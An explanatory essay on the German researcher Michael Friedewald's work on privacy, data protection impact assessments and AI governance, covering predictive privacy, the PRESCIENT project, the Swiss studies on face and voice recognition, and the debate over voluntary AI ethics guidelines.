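# Michael Friedewald on the ethical governance of emerging technologies and AI

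## Friedewald's role and his account of what AI changes

Michael Friedewald is a German researcher who studies how information technology affects privacy and how public policy might respond. He coordinates the business unit for information and communication technologies at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (Fraunhofer ISI) in Karlsruhe. His institute profile, *Dr. Michael Friedewald*, lists studies in electrical engineering, economics and the history of technology, a doctoral thesis on the roots of personal computing, and work at the institute since 1999. Fraunhofer ISI is part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German applied research organisation funded by government base funding and contracts. Much of Friedewald's work there is technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely effects on society early enough to inform decisions about it.

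He also coordinates Plattform Privatheit, a German research network on privacy funded by the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space. The network links interdisciplinary projects, holds a yearly conference and publishes policy papers. Fraunhofer ISI runs it with a group at the University of Kassel. According to Friedewald, Roßnagel and colleagues (2025) in *Freiheit in digitalen Infrastrukturen*, it grew in 2021 out of Forum Privatheit, which had started in 2013. The ministry's funding continues, and Fraunhofer IESE's *Project Kickoff for ddpp* announces a project under the same funding line that runs until June 2029. idw's press release *Innovation and Data Protection* (September 2026) quotes Friedewald as the network's coordinator.

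Friedewald's views on AI appear mostly in the network's conference volumes, which he edits with the legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel and others. The 2022 volume covers AI and democracy. *Daten-Fairness in einer globalisierten Welt* (2023) covers fairness in the international data economy, *Data Sharing* (2024) covers who gains when people share data, and the 2025 volume covers digital infrastructures. Friedewald is responsible for the chapters only as editor. He is a co-author of the introductions, but they don't identify which sentences are his and which are Roßnagel's.

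Informational self-determination is the right to decide, in principle, how others disclose and use one's personal data. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived it from the constitution in a 1983 judgment on a national census.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It requires a legal basis, such as consent, for every use of personal data, ties the use to a stated purpose, and gives people rights to see, correct and delete the data others hold on them. The regulation does not cover anonymous data, because it applies only to personal data, which it defines, in the wording of Fraunhofer ISI's *Data Protection Policy*, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person".

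The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses and sets the strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. It was still a draft in 2022.

### Inference from other people's data

Friedewald and Roßnagel wrote the introduction to *Künstliche Intelligenz, Demokratie und Privatheit* ("Artificial intelligence, democracy and privacy"), a volume from a conference held in November 2021. In *Einleitung* (2022), they observe that people have usually defended privacy as a shield for the individual against illegitimate surveillance and influence. AI adds risks to groups and to society as a whole. Someone whose personal data a company processes has legal remedies, but the members of a group that an algorithm has put together may not know that they belong to it, or what follows from belonging.

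A company can infer sensitive information that a person never disclosed by using records of what many people do, such as the pages they open, the things they buy and the posts they like. Some of these people have also disclosed a sensitive trait, such as an illness or their sexual orientation. The company uses their records to build a statistical model of which habits go with the trait. It then applies the model to the habits of someone who disclosed nothing, to estimate whether she has the trait too. The estimate places her in a group, such as "probably ill", and the company treats her as it treats the group, for example by showing her a different advertisement, charging her a higher price or not offering her a job interview. Building the model doesn't require names, so the company can delete them beforehand.

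In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 of an online shop's 100,000 customers fill in a voluntary health questionnaire, and 500 of them (5%) report a certain chronic illness. The shop deletes the names and finds that 400 of the 10,000 share a particular pattern of purchases. Of those 400, 120 (30%) report the illness, six times the average rate. If the pattern is equally common among the 90,000 customers who never answered, 3,600 of them show it. The shop passes their names to an insurer, which adds €10 a month to their premiums. If the 30% rate also holds, 1,080 of them pay more because of an illness they chose not to disclose, and the other 2,520 pay more even though they don't have it.

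Data protection law provides little basis for objection until late in this example. The questionnaires without names are no longer personal data if the shop has anonymised them properly. The rule that links the purchases to a 30% risk does not describe any particular person. The purchase records of the 3,600 are personal data, but they look harmless, and the shop has a lawful reason to keep them. A sensitive statement about an identifiable customer appears only at the end, as a flag she does not know about. Friedewald and Roßnagel conclude that data protection rules are ineffective in such cases because statistical methods often work without personal data in the legal sense.

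That is too sweeping for the last step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a lender's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, which infers from a borrower's name and address that she is a woman in a small town. The paper treats this inference as personal data under the GDPR. By the same reasoning, the regulation covers the flag on the shop's customer, and she may ask to see it. The gap is in the earlier steps, with the anonymised questionnaires and the model. There is also a gap in the rights themselves, because a customer can ask about her own record, but neither she nor a patients' association can ask which groups the shop can pick out. When the constitutional court warned in 1983 that no data are trivial, it was thinking of harmless facts about one person that reveal more about the same person.

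### Mühlhoff's proposal

In *Predictive Privacy*, the opening chapter of the 2022 volume, Rainer Mühlhoff of the University of Osnabrück wants to close the gap by protecting what he calls predictive privacy. He defines a violation as predicting sensitive information about a person or group, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment (Mühlhoff, 2022). This applies whether or not the prediction is correct, so in the example, the 2,520 customers without the illness and the 1,080 with it have the same complaint.

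Friedewald and Roßnagel summarise Mühlhoff's remedy as two demands. The law should treat predicted information like personal data, and it should forbid creating predictive risk models in defined fields, such as detention decisions. Mühlhoff's chapter also proposes bringing anonymised data under the GDPR, so that using them would require a legal basis. Anyone building a predictive model would have to state its purpose and obtain approval first. Consent would count only where the consequences fall on the person who gives it, since in the example 10,000 people who filled in a form made it possible to predict information about the other 90,000. Groups and the public would gain rights to inspect models and have discriminatory ones corrected or deleted.

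Mühlhoff (2023) calls the misuse of trained models for secondary purposes perhaps the most serious data protection risk in AI at present, using medical research as his example. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *New paper* announces a 2024 article that extends the argument to law.

The introduction reports Mühlhoff's demands in indirect speech, and Friedewald does not judge them there. Roßnagel, writing alone in a book that Friedewald co-edited, had argued in 2018 for modernising the GDPR to counter the danger from predicted information. Roßnagel disagrees with Mühlhoff on one legal point. Mühlhoff reads current practice as letting a company satisfy a deletion request by anonymising the data, but Roßnagel denies that anonymisation is equivalent to deletion.

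The strongest objection is that this is no longer about privacy. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports the votes of an expert panel on artificial datasets that imitate real ones. Eleven of 13 panelists agreed that disclosure of a trait is a meaningful risk only for people whose records are in the dataset, and that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else "requires a broader ethical framework". Epidemiologists learn from some patients what is probably true of others, and if that violates the others' privacy, much useful research would need special permission. Mühlhoff replies that he wants a prohibition with exceptions, not a blanket ban, and a public debate about which uses benefit society. But someone must then decide in advance which correlations researchers and firms may look for. The harm he describes is unequal treatment, and a rule against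 the insurer's surcharge would address it without restricting the questionnaires.

Still, a rule against the surcharge works only if somebody notices. No customer will go to court over €10 a month, even though the insurer collects €36,000 a month from all 3,600. Mühlhoff himself makes this argument for acting early and collectively, and it is a good one. It supports his demand on predicted information, and a ban in fields like detention, better than licences for every model.

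In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) dispute a different premise, that AI can infer "everything from everything". They argue that this belief credits the technology with abilities it has not been shown to have. Developers often force a complex trait to fit data that barely represent it, a shortcut Engelmann and Nissenbaum call conceptual overfitting. This criticism applies to Friedewald and Roßnagel, who write of AI "extracting" private information from innocuous datasets, as if the data already contained it. In the example, seven in ten flags are false. Mühlhoff's definition survives the criticism because it does not depend on accuracy. Engelmann and Nissenbaum agree with Friedewald, Roßnagel and Mühlhoff that a law that sorts data only by type will be inadequate. They want the law to consider also who passes information to whom, and for what purpose.

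### Bots, forgeries and people less able to protect themselves

The rest of the 2022 diagnosis concerns public debate. Social bots are programs that pose as human participants online. Friedewald and Roßnagel find them reasonable for answering simple customer questions. In a political argument, though, they can create the false impression that real people hold an opinion, and since many people like to side with the majority, a large number of bots can change what the majority thinks. This mechanism is plausible, but Friedewald and Roßnagel cite no measurement of how many opinions bots have changed.

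Deepfakes are synthetic images, video or sound that seem authentic. In their account, deepfakes harm individuals mainly through revenge pornography and harm politics through deception. They cite the forged calls that European politicians received in June 2022 from someone posing as Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko. Recommendation algorithms make the problem worse, because false but popular material often has more effect than the correction.

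These practices reach everyone, but some people can do less about them than others. Friedewald and Roßnagel name children, adolescents and older people as especially exposed to technologies that probe and steer behaviour. They conclude that society must support these groups collectively rather than leave protection to each person's skill. They add that people change over a lifetime, so old data may reveal little about who someone is now. In one chapter of the volume, Roger von Laufenberg describes how developers of fall detection for care homes pictured older people as frail, gave them no say in the design, and ended up with a system built for comprehensive surveillance. In February 2026 the network Plattform Privatheit called for better data protection for children (*Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Plattform Privatheit’*, 2026). The statement came from the network, not from Friedewald personally.

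### From narrow classifiers to infrastructure

In 2022, Friedewald and Roßnagel described existing AI as mostly "weak AI". Such systems reproduce single abilities, above all recognising and classifying, within a narrow task and without any grasp of the concepts behind it. This description is now out of date, because general-purpose models that write, program and converse have since come into everyday use, and agents have begun to carry out long tasks with them.

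The account of inference has aged better. The shop in the example needed a questionnaire to learn its pattern. A large language model has already learned patterns from vast amounts of text and can guess a user's preferences, intentions and goals from conversation alone, which is why Engelmann and Nissenbaum call such models "inference machines". It is now even harder to identify the people whose data made the guess possible.

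By 2025 the emphasis had moved to power, the subject of the introduction to *Freiheit in digitalen Infrastrukturen* ("Freedom in digital infrastructures"), which has four authors, with Roßnagel first and Friedewald second. Friedewald and colleagues treat search engines, social networks and cloud services as infrastructure, comparable to roads or the water supply. Infrastructure that must process personal data to function cannot depend on each user's separate consent, so self-determination is reduced to accepting or refusing digital life altogether. They see large language models as the newest such infrastructure. The companies that already own the data, the computing capacity and the cloud also control these models, and other developers can only adapt what these companies offer. This description fits Google or Microsoft better than OpenAI, which trains leading models of its own, though largely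 on computing capacity that others provide.

Their criticism of the law has shifted accordingly. In 2022 they objected that statistical inference could fall outside the definition of personal data. In 2025 they object that the GDPR addresses individual controllers and processing operations, while the AI Act looks mainly at single products and covers infrastructure at best indirectly, for example through risk and impact assessments. Neither law regulates how dependence on a handful of providers affects freedom. The four authors call the EU's rules sensible first steps and leave open whether they will suffice. They would go further through constitutional law, binding providers more strictly to fundamental rights the more a society depends on them, up to the standard that binds the state.

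The 2025 introduction does not discuss AI agents. An agent that buys, books and writes on somebody's behalf can gather in one memory the kind of inferences that used to be spread across many companies' models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore adds a duty that the introduction lacks, which is that whoever deploys an agent must know what it infers about people.

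## Assessing a technology before it is widely used

A company can check what its AI system infers about people before anyone complains. Friedewald has worked on this kind of early assessment since at least 2010. In January of that year, Fraunhofer ISI began coordinating PRESCIENT, a three-year EU-funded project on privacy and ethics in emerging technologies, with partners in London, Rome and Brussels.

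In *Privacy, data protection and emerging sciences and technologies*, Friedewald, Wright and colleagues (2010) want to rethink privacy because, if it is only an individual's interest, it can look like a luxury when opponents appeal to something that benefits everyone, such as security or efficient commerce. They also distinguish privacy from data protection. A right to privacy forbids interference by default, whereas data protection law lets an organisation process personal data if it meets certain conditions. An organisation can meet all these conditions and still intrude on someone's privacy. In a shorter paper of the same title, Friedewald and Wright (2010) add that people still broadly accept the values behind the old rules, but that the concepts and laws date from before the networked society.

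One premise of the 2010 argument is now outdated. Friedewald and his co-authors described new technologies as light, dispersed and largely controlled by individuals, citizens' groups and small enterprises. The introduction he co-wrote in 2025 describes nearly the opposite, with a few companies owning the infrastructure. The case for a wider idea of privacy still holds, because it depends on what the technologies can reveal.

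### Seven types of privacy

In *Seven Types of Privacy*, Finn, Wright and Friedewald (2013) developed that wider idea from case studies. The privacy scholar Roger Clarke had distinguished four types, covering the person, personal data, behaviour and communication. The project team reworked these and added thoughts and feelings, location and space, and association. The examples below come from the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research.

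| Type of privacy | What it protects | A technology that affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The body and its characteristics | Airport body scanners can show implants or a colostomy bag |
| Thoughts and feelings | Keeping them to oneself | Brain-computer interfaces may pick up patterns that hint at thoughts |
| Location and space | Moving about untracked, and solitude | Travel cards with radio chips record journeys |
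| Data and image | Control over one's data and pictures | Genome sequencing can yield a rough picture of someone, including hair colour and height |
| Behaviour and action | Habits, politics and religious practice | Behavioural biometrics, which measure how people act, can mark unusual conduct as abnormal |
| Communication | Conversations, letters and calls | Speech recognition can monitor talk about chosen topics |
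| Association | Meeting whomever one likes | Drones with face recognition can reveal who belongs to a group |

Body scanners show why the project team thought data protection was too narrow a concern. Encryption and software that replaces the naked image with a generic figure limit who sees what, but they don't help a passenger who objects to the scan on religious grounds and cannot fly without it. According to the CORDIS summary, the European Commission would not support scanners in EU airports until such problems had also been dealt with.

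Finn, Wright and Friedewald suggest keeping the concept of privacy imprecise, so that people can recognise new dimensions of it as technology changes. The drawback is that their types of privacy overlap and give an assessor no threshold for when an intrusion is bad enough to stop a project. The types are most useful for prompting questions that a lawyer checking compliance might not ask.

### Joining privacy and ethics

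When PRESCIENT began, organisations in Australia, Canada and the United States had been using privacy impact assessments for more than a decade. These examine how a planned project will affect privacy while its managers can still change the plans. Britain's data protection authority had only recently introduced the assessments to Europe.

Wright (2010), in *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology*, bases his assessment on four principles from medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. He adds a section on privacy and data protection. Under each heading he gives the developer questions to discuss with the people affected, because he thinks fixed rules work poorly when contexts differ. The project manager first lists the stakeholders, and should let others join. They discuss the questions, assess the risks and look for safeguards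 or another way to reach the same goal. A third party reviews the work, and the organisation keeps responding to complaints after launch. Wright uses Google Buzz as an example of what happens without such an assessment. Google launched this social network in February 2010 by turning Gmail users' frequent contacts into a network without asking them, and had to change it within days.

Wright and Friedewald (2013), in *Integrating privacy and ethical impact assessments*, observe that methods existed for both kinds of assessment but nobody had integrated them. Integration is most clearly justified where the two conflict. For example, a laboratory that anonymises DNA samples protects the donors' privacy but can no longer warn a donor whose sample later shows a disease risk. A privacy assessment covers the safeguard and an ethical assessment covers the harm, but in a joint assessment the same people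 would have to consider both before the laboratory settled its procedure. The final report therefore calls for "pluralistic" assessments that cover privacy, ethical and social risks together, with regular updates and sanctions for organisations that break the rules.

### The compulsory version

EU lawmakers made only part of this compulsory. The Commission's January 2012 draft of the GDPR already included a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the final regulation requires one where processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and organisations that fail to carry it out can be fined. Friedewald's article *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2017) sets out a five-phase procedure that he had developed with colleagues from Forum Privatheit and others: preparation, assessment, measures, reporting and review.

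The fall-detection systems that Roger von Laufenberg discusses in the 2022 volume make a good test case. In this invented example, a care home with 60 residents wants to put a camera in every bedroom. Software analyses the pictures, and when it detects a fall it sends the night staff an alarm with a live view of the room.

The home's management must first decide whether it needs an assessment. Under the GDPR, three cases always count as high-risk: extensive profiling, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Sixty residents may not be "large-scale", but the list is not exhaustive, and new technology that watches frail people in their bedrooms is a strong candidate under the general test for high risk. Other cases are less clear. In early 2017 the French data protection authority expected the duty to apply rarely, while the authority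 in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein expected it to apply very often. Friedewald points out that an organisation cannot seriously conclude that the risk is low without estimating it, so management must do some of the work even if it decides that it doesn't need an assessment.

The management then appoints a team and takes advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. The team describes what the cameras record, where the pictures go and who can open them. It lists the people affected, including residents, visitors and night staff, and identifies the legal basis. Consent is difficult here. Wright asks what should happen when a person with early dementia refuses an electronic tag in lucid moments but their adult children want it, and the same question arises with a camera.

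In the assessment phase, the team consults the people affected. The GDPR calls for this but allows exceptions to protect commercial or public interests. Friedewald expects extensive consultation to remain rare because it takes time, requires specialist knowledge and may expose an unfinished product to critics. He wants organisations to involve at least the works council or employees who deal directly with the people affected. That minimum is too low for a care home, because carers may not know what residents would object to.

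Next the team checks the system against six protection goals:

- Availability: the alarm still works when the network fails.
- Integrity: nobody can alter the alarm records unnoticed.
- Confidentiality: only the staff on duty can open the live view.
- Unlinkability: managers cannot combine alarms with rosters to rate the night staff.
- Transparency: residents and relatives can find out what the camera does.
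- Intervenability: a resident can have it switched off.

These goals can conflict, since a resident who switches off the camera also loses the alarm. The team must also ask who might misuse the system and why, and Friedewald insists that the organisation include itself among the possible misusers.

He also warns against rating the risk only by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its probability, as ordinary risk management does. Data protection concerns fundamental rights, and an intrusion can be serious even if no data leaks. Suppose the software mistakes some other movement for a fall once a week in each of the 60 rooms, and residents really fall twice a week in total. Even with no hacker involved and the system working as its makers intended, staff receive 62 live views a week, 60 of which show someone who has not fallen and may be undressing.

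In the third phase the home chooses, installs and tests safeguards. As an example of privacy by design, it could require cameras that analyse pictures on the device, store nothing and send only a room number, so that a carer knocks and looks in. Each of the 60 false alarms then leads to a knock at night, which is less intrusive but still a burden, so the team records it as a remaining risk. The team also documents that the whole system complies with the GDPR.

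The home then writes a report and, if it follows Friedewald's advice, publishes at least a short version. He would let the home omit trade secrets and the analysis of remaining risks, which an attacker could use, but not unfavourable findings. In the last phase, the home monitors whether the safeguards work. It must repeat the assessment if the risk changes, for instance if the system starts inferring early dementia from the way residents walk after an update. The EU's data protection authorities recommended a check at least every three years.

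This procedure would have caught the live views. It might have missed von Laufenberg's wider complaint about treating old people as frail bodies to be watched, or the possibility that the home uses the cameras to justify having fewer night staff. Friedewald regrets that the GDPR's assessment covers only effects on individuals, and would like it to include groups, other rights such as freedom of expression, and social and ethical effects. An assessor who wants to go further can, because Article 35 refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, but the law does not oblige the home to ask Wright's questions.

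### A full assessment: voice, speech and face recognition

Friedewald has also worked on assessments of whole fields of technology. *Automatisierte Erkennung von Stimme, Sprache und Gesicht* ("Automated recognition of voice, speech and face"; Karaboga, Frei et al., 2022) examines eight applications. His Fraunhofer colleague Murat Karaboga led the study for TA-SWISS, the technology assessment foundation of the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences. Friedewald is the fifth of six authors, and TA-SWISS's *Speech, speaker and facial recognition* lists him in the project group.

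The team reviewed the literature and media reports, held focus groups with citizens, questioned two police forces and a bank, and commissioned a representative online survey of 1,000 people. The eight applications range from products already in use, such as smart speakers, to "universal identification", the still hypothetical use of smart glasses to identify every passer-by. For each, the team asked whether the technology works, whether it is legal, what ethical problems it raises and what the public thinks of it.

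Voice and face recognition technologies vary widely in how well they work. Smart speakers and voice authentication in telephone banking are already reliable. Emotion recognition has a more basic problem: emotions have no clear boundaries, and software cannot sort them into categories that science has not established. Karaboga and colleagues also distrust published accuracy figures, since most come from laboratories, while manufacturers keep much of the rest secret. The summary for general readers, TA-SWISS's *Auf Schritt und Tritt beobachtet* (2022), reports that researchers could detect Parkinson's disease from a spoken "aah" with almost 99% accuracy. It also describes a 2006 test of face recognition by German police at Mainz railway station, which identified 30% of the people sought, against a target of 80%.

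Software that is 99% accurate can still be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose an insurer screens 10,000 callers for a disease that 100 of them have, and the software is right about 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. It flags 99 sick callers and 99 healthy ones, so half the people it flags don't have the disease.

The survey, from October 2021, found no general hostility to the technology. A third of respondents supported police use of face recognition, just under a third opposed it, and a third said they knew too little about it. A narrow majority favoured it in sports stadiums, although Swiss law provides no basis for that. But 56% rejected outright its use in schools to monitor pupils' attention, and 51% had serious concerns about universal identification. Most respondents (65%) worried that emotion recognition software would not work correctly. Karaboga and colleagues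 treat the favourable answers with caution because many respondents believed, perhaps wrongly, that machines would reduce human discrimination and that trustworthy people would operate them.

The six authors recommend banning state-run real-time surveillance and social credit systems. They would also ban fully automated decisions based on these technologies in important areas such as health, policing, lending and work, where trained staff should check and approve the results. A third ban would cover smart glasses and similar inconspicuous devices that can covertly identify people in public. The authors also want a moratorium on recognising emotions and diseases in sensitive areas until the systems are proven reliable, and an outright ban on using such systems to select job applicants. Public bodies would need an explicit law before using any of the technologies.

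The moratorium is the weakest of these proposals because it would end once the technology was reliable, and according to the study, even a largely error-free system would be dangerous. An insurer that could reliably detect depression from a caller's voice would have more power over her than one with unreliable software. The bans on surveillance and covert identification don't have this problem, because they rest on fundamental rights and would still make sense if the technology worked perfectly.

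### Who assesses, who reads the result, and when

Under the GDPR, the organisation that wants to use the data also judges the risk of doing so. Friedewald calls this a central conflict of interest. He proposes that an outside auditor or the data protection authority check the assessment afterwards, and suggests that this check could lead to a certificate. But the check is optional in his procedure, and the GDPR does not require the organisation to publish the assessment.

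The cantonal police forces of Aargau and St. Gallen, two Swiss forces in the 2022 study, are an example of what can happen, although the GDPR does not bind them. Both use face recognition to search for suspects and carried out a data protection impact assessment. TA-SWISS reports that they were trying to act lawfully and kept the data on servers without an internet connection. Yet neither force published the results or had an independent body test its system. Both also saw no need to inform people whose faces the software had searched, arguing that it makes no fundamental difference whether software or a person looks through the pictures. That is a poor argument, because an officer cannot compare one face with a large database in seconds, and an outside reader of the assessments might have pointed this out.

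TA-SWISS separates the roles better. It pays researchers who don't sell the technology, and a group of ten, including a lawyer, a software developer and a member of Amnesty International, advised on the recognition study. But nobody has to follow the advice, and it arrives slowly. TA-SWISS says it usually takes two to three years to go from choosing a topic to releasing the report.

Friedewald cites the Collingridge dilemma, which affects every kind of assessment. Early on, developers can still change a technology but nobody knows its effects well, and by the time the effects are clear, the main design decisions are hard to reverse. He proposes repeating the assessment throughout a project's life. This helps an organisation that builds its own system more than it helps the care home. The GDPR places the duty to assess on whoever operates the system, but the home buys a product whose developer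 has already decided what the camera captures, so the home's strongest option is to refuse to buy it.

University of Zurich's *Deepfakes and manipulated realities* lists Friedewald among the three Fraunhofer researchers leading a second Swiss study, and he is one of 12 authors of the resulting report. Its short version, TA-SWISS's *Eyes and Ears on the Test Bench* (2024), describes a public survey with an online experiment, interviews with journalists, officials and politicians, and a test of two free deepfake detectors. Both gave false results and declared some genuine videos fake. The main recommendations are that authorities should force large platforms to delete deepfakes that harm individuals, and that the state should fund advice centres for victims. Programs that make videos from a written prompt were still rudimentary in 2024, and the study predicted convincing ones in the near future.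 These now exist, so the forecast was right about the direction, but a test of two detectors from that time is little guide to detecting today's videos.

These methods are harder still to apply to general-purpose AI. Friedewald's 2017 procedure starts from a description of the processing and its purposes, but a model that can write care plans, screen job applicants and hold a conversation has no single purpose to describe. The Swiss recognition study, published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, divided its field into eight applications and judged each separately, which is workable when there are few uses.

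A care home can still assess its own use of such a model, but it cannot assess the effect of thousands of organisations relying on the same one. Friedewald criticised the older German law for this gap in 2017. Each operator had to examine only its own processing, so nobody looked at the cumulative effects of technologies working together. The criticism also applies to the GDPR's assessment, and his five phases contain no step that addresses it.

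## What ethics guidelines can do, and what needs law and design

An impact assessment covers one organisation's use of a system. Ethics guidelines apply more widely, because governments, companies and professional associations write them for everyone who builds or uses AI. They set out principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy, and are usually voluntary. By 2020 the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had listed 167 of them, according to Tobias Keber's introduction to *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik* (2024), edited by Brink, Grimm and colleagues.

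Friedewald appears not to have made a sustained argument about these guidelines. His public statements concern law and technology. In a press release, Forum Privatheit's *Im Omnibus in die neue Datenschutzwelt* (2018), he compares data protection with environmental protection, where it also took people a while to see that regulation can lead to innovation and profit. Another release that month (Forum Privatheit, 2018) quotes him asking for specific, risk-based rules for digital health care and smart cities. The introduction to *Die Zukunft von Privatheit und Selbstbestimmung* (2022), which Roßnagel and Friedewald edited, comes closest to addressing guidelines when it warns that even the best normative concept is useless unless strong enough political forces take it up and enforce it. The warning is about concepts of privacy, but it applies equally to ethics guidelines. Positions on the guidelines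 themselves come from the groups he coordinates.

### Two documents from Forum Privatheit

Forum Privatheit held a public panel discussion in Munich in 2018. Its press release, *Wer bei Digitalisierungsfragen nicht über Ethik redet, verliert die Orientierung* ("Anyone who doesn't talk about ethics in questions of digitalisation loses their bearings"), takes its title from Wolf-Dieter Lukas, an official at the research ministry that funded the network. Lukas also warned that people who talk only about ethics make no progress.

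The other panelists were more interested in technology and institutions. Marit Hansen, a member of the Forum and data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, wanted privacy-friendly technology to move from research into practice. The sociologist Jörn Lamla asked whether data protection authorities and consumer groups are still equipped for their work, or whether consumer policy must become part of technology design. None of the speakers quoted in the release proposes an ethics code, and Friedewald appears only as project coordinator. Earlier that year, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited millions of Facebook profiles, Forum Privatheit had called for more effective regulation, consumer protection and public education in *Wir dürfen das Wohl und Wehe der Demokratie nicht einzelnen Internet-Unternehmen überlassen* (2018).

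The network's fullest statement on AI is a 2020 policy paper, *Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz für die menschliche Selbstbestimmung* ("Risks of artificial intelligence for human self-determination"). The media ethicist Thilo Hagendorff wrote it with Geminn and five others, including Murat Karaboga, who later led the Swiss recognition study. Friedewald is the contact person, not an author.

The seven authors reject the idea that self-determination means deciding independently of everyone else. Even technically skilled people can't understand every system they use, so they have to trust programmers, companies and the experts who check the code. This explains why so few of the recommendations depend on what individuals do for themselves. Barbara Ferrarese, the network's press officer, numbers 15 of them in a short version, *Der Einfluss künstlicher Intelligenz auf menschliche Selbstbestimmung*.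 They fall roughly into these groups:

| Instrument | Number | What the recommendations ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 5 | Democratically set fairness criteria; stricter rules for more harmful systems; a duty on manufacturers to assess their products; limits on state use, including a ban on personality profiles of citizens; a review of each field of use to find where rules are missing |
| Design | 4 | Training data as free of discrimination as possible; built-in data protection; decisions that people can follow; technical protection of confidentiality |
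| Oversight | 4 | Advice from supervisory authorities; independent checks and certificates; a role for consumer groups, unions and trade associations; room for co-regulation and self-regulation |
| Education | 1 | Helping consumers to judge AI critically and take part in shaping it |
| Professional ethics | 1 | Voluntary commitments by AI developers |

At most three of the 15 recommendations rely on voluntary conduct, and only the last does so entirely. The oversight recommendations on self-regulation and on letting associations write rules of conduct for their own sector do so partly. The policy paper covers developers' commitments in a single sentence and doesn't specify who would write or check them, or what would happen to a developer who broke them.

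The case for law starts with a gap in the GDPR, which restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. The restriction seems not to apply if a bank employee approves whatever the credit software recommends, even though the employee decides in name only. The EU's Court of Justice later narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

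Hagendorff and colleagues follow the Data Ethics Commission, which the German government set up in 2018, in proposing new rules based on a system's potential for harm. Systems with little or no such potential would need no special rules. As the potential rises, the law would require transparency and risk assessments, then approval before launch, and at the highest level it would ban the system. The commission had not settled who would classify each system. The policy paper suggests that manufacturers could do it themselves, with a right to advice from the authorities and deterrent penalties for obvious, deliberate misclassification. A manufacturer that was merely too optimistic about its own product would be unlikely to be penalised. Self-classification would spare the authorities work, but it recreates the conflict of interest that Friedewald had criticised in impact assessments three years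 earlier.

The full paper also recommends a sufficient variety of decision systems, which Ferrarese's list omits. If many employers screen applicants with the same biased program, an applicant it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply. A code of conduct for each employer would miss this cumulative effect, and so would an impact assessment.

### What survives of the case against guidelines

Ethics guidelines mostly use the same terms. Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 of them in 2019 and found transparency in 73, fairness or justice in 68 and privacy in 47. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, also compared guidelines, covering what they omit as well as where they overlap. Critics object that such agreement is easy to reach because the terms are so vague that a company can promise fairness without knowing what it would have to change.

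Defenders of guidelines have a good answer to this, which is that a guideline needs only a requirement that someone can check, not a technical solution. For example, "publish a list of the roles that can open users' records, with reasons" can be checked, while "respect privacy" is too vague. Statutes can also be vague, and some guidelines already contain dozens of fairly specific requirements, so vagueness is a fault of bad guidelines rather than of guidelines in general.

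Conflicts between principles, or between two versions of the same principle, are harder to deal with. Suppose a bank's software flags borrowers who are likely to default. In group A, 50 of 100 borrowers will default, and in group B, 20 of 100. In each group, the software catches 80% of the defaulters and 80% of its flags are correct, so it seems fair by both measures. It flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, four of them wrongly. But group A has only 50 reliable borrowers and group B has 80, so a reliable borrower's risk of a false flag is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. As long as default rates differ and the software makes mistakes, the bank can equalise this risk only by giving up one of the other two equalities.

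A guideline that only demands fairness does not tell the bank which to give up. Defenders reply that it can require the bank to choose a measure, explain the choice and publish it. That would help, but the bank would still make the choice, and it would probably pick the measure that suits its business. Under the democratically set criteria in the 2020 paper, the choice would no longer be the bank's.

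The objection that ethics guidelines lack enforcement largely holds. FIfF, a German association of computing professionals, published a useful test in its magazine, which requires a company that commits itself to ethical conduct to make clear how it ensures compliance, who oversees it and what follows from a breach. Defenders concede that guidelines can't be enforced on their own, but argue that legislators can refer to them, standards bodies can develop them into technical standards, and companies can make legally binding promises. One of their examples is the CE mark, which many manufacturers put on their own products to declare that they meet EU requirements. This example supports the objection more than the defence, since the CE mark works because the law requires it and authorities can take a falsely marked product off the market.

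The last charge is that companies use guidelines to keep regulation away. In the same issue of its magazine, FIfF warned that codes must never replace legislation, since voluntary commitments had repeatedly served as an excuse to avoid responsibility. Keber finds the related charge of "ethics washing", or using ethics as a fig leaf, partly valid. It is harder to establish whether guidelines have delayed any particular law. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines. The think tank cep describes them as non-binding and says they offer help with "ethical" and "robust" AI but not with "lawful" AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Keber sees part of the ethical debate reflected in it. Guidelines can evidently contribute to later legislation, provided that legislators follow up on them.

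In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested whether a code of ethics changes the decisions software developers make. They presented ethical decisions to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, had no observable effect on their answers. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the US government obtained from 2023 onwards. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%.

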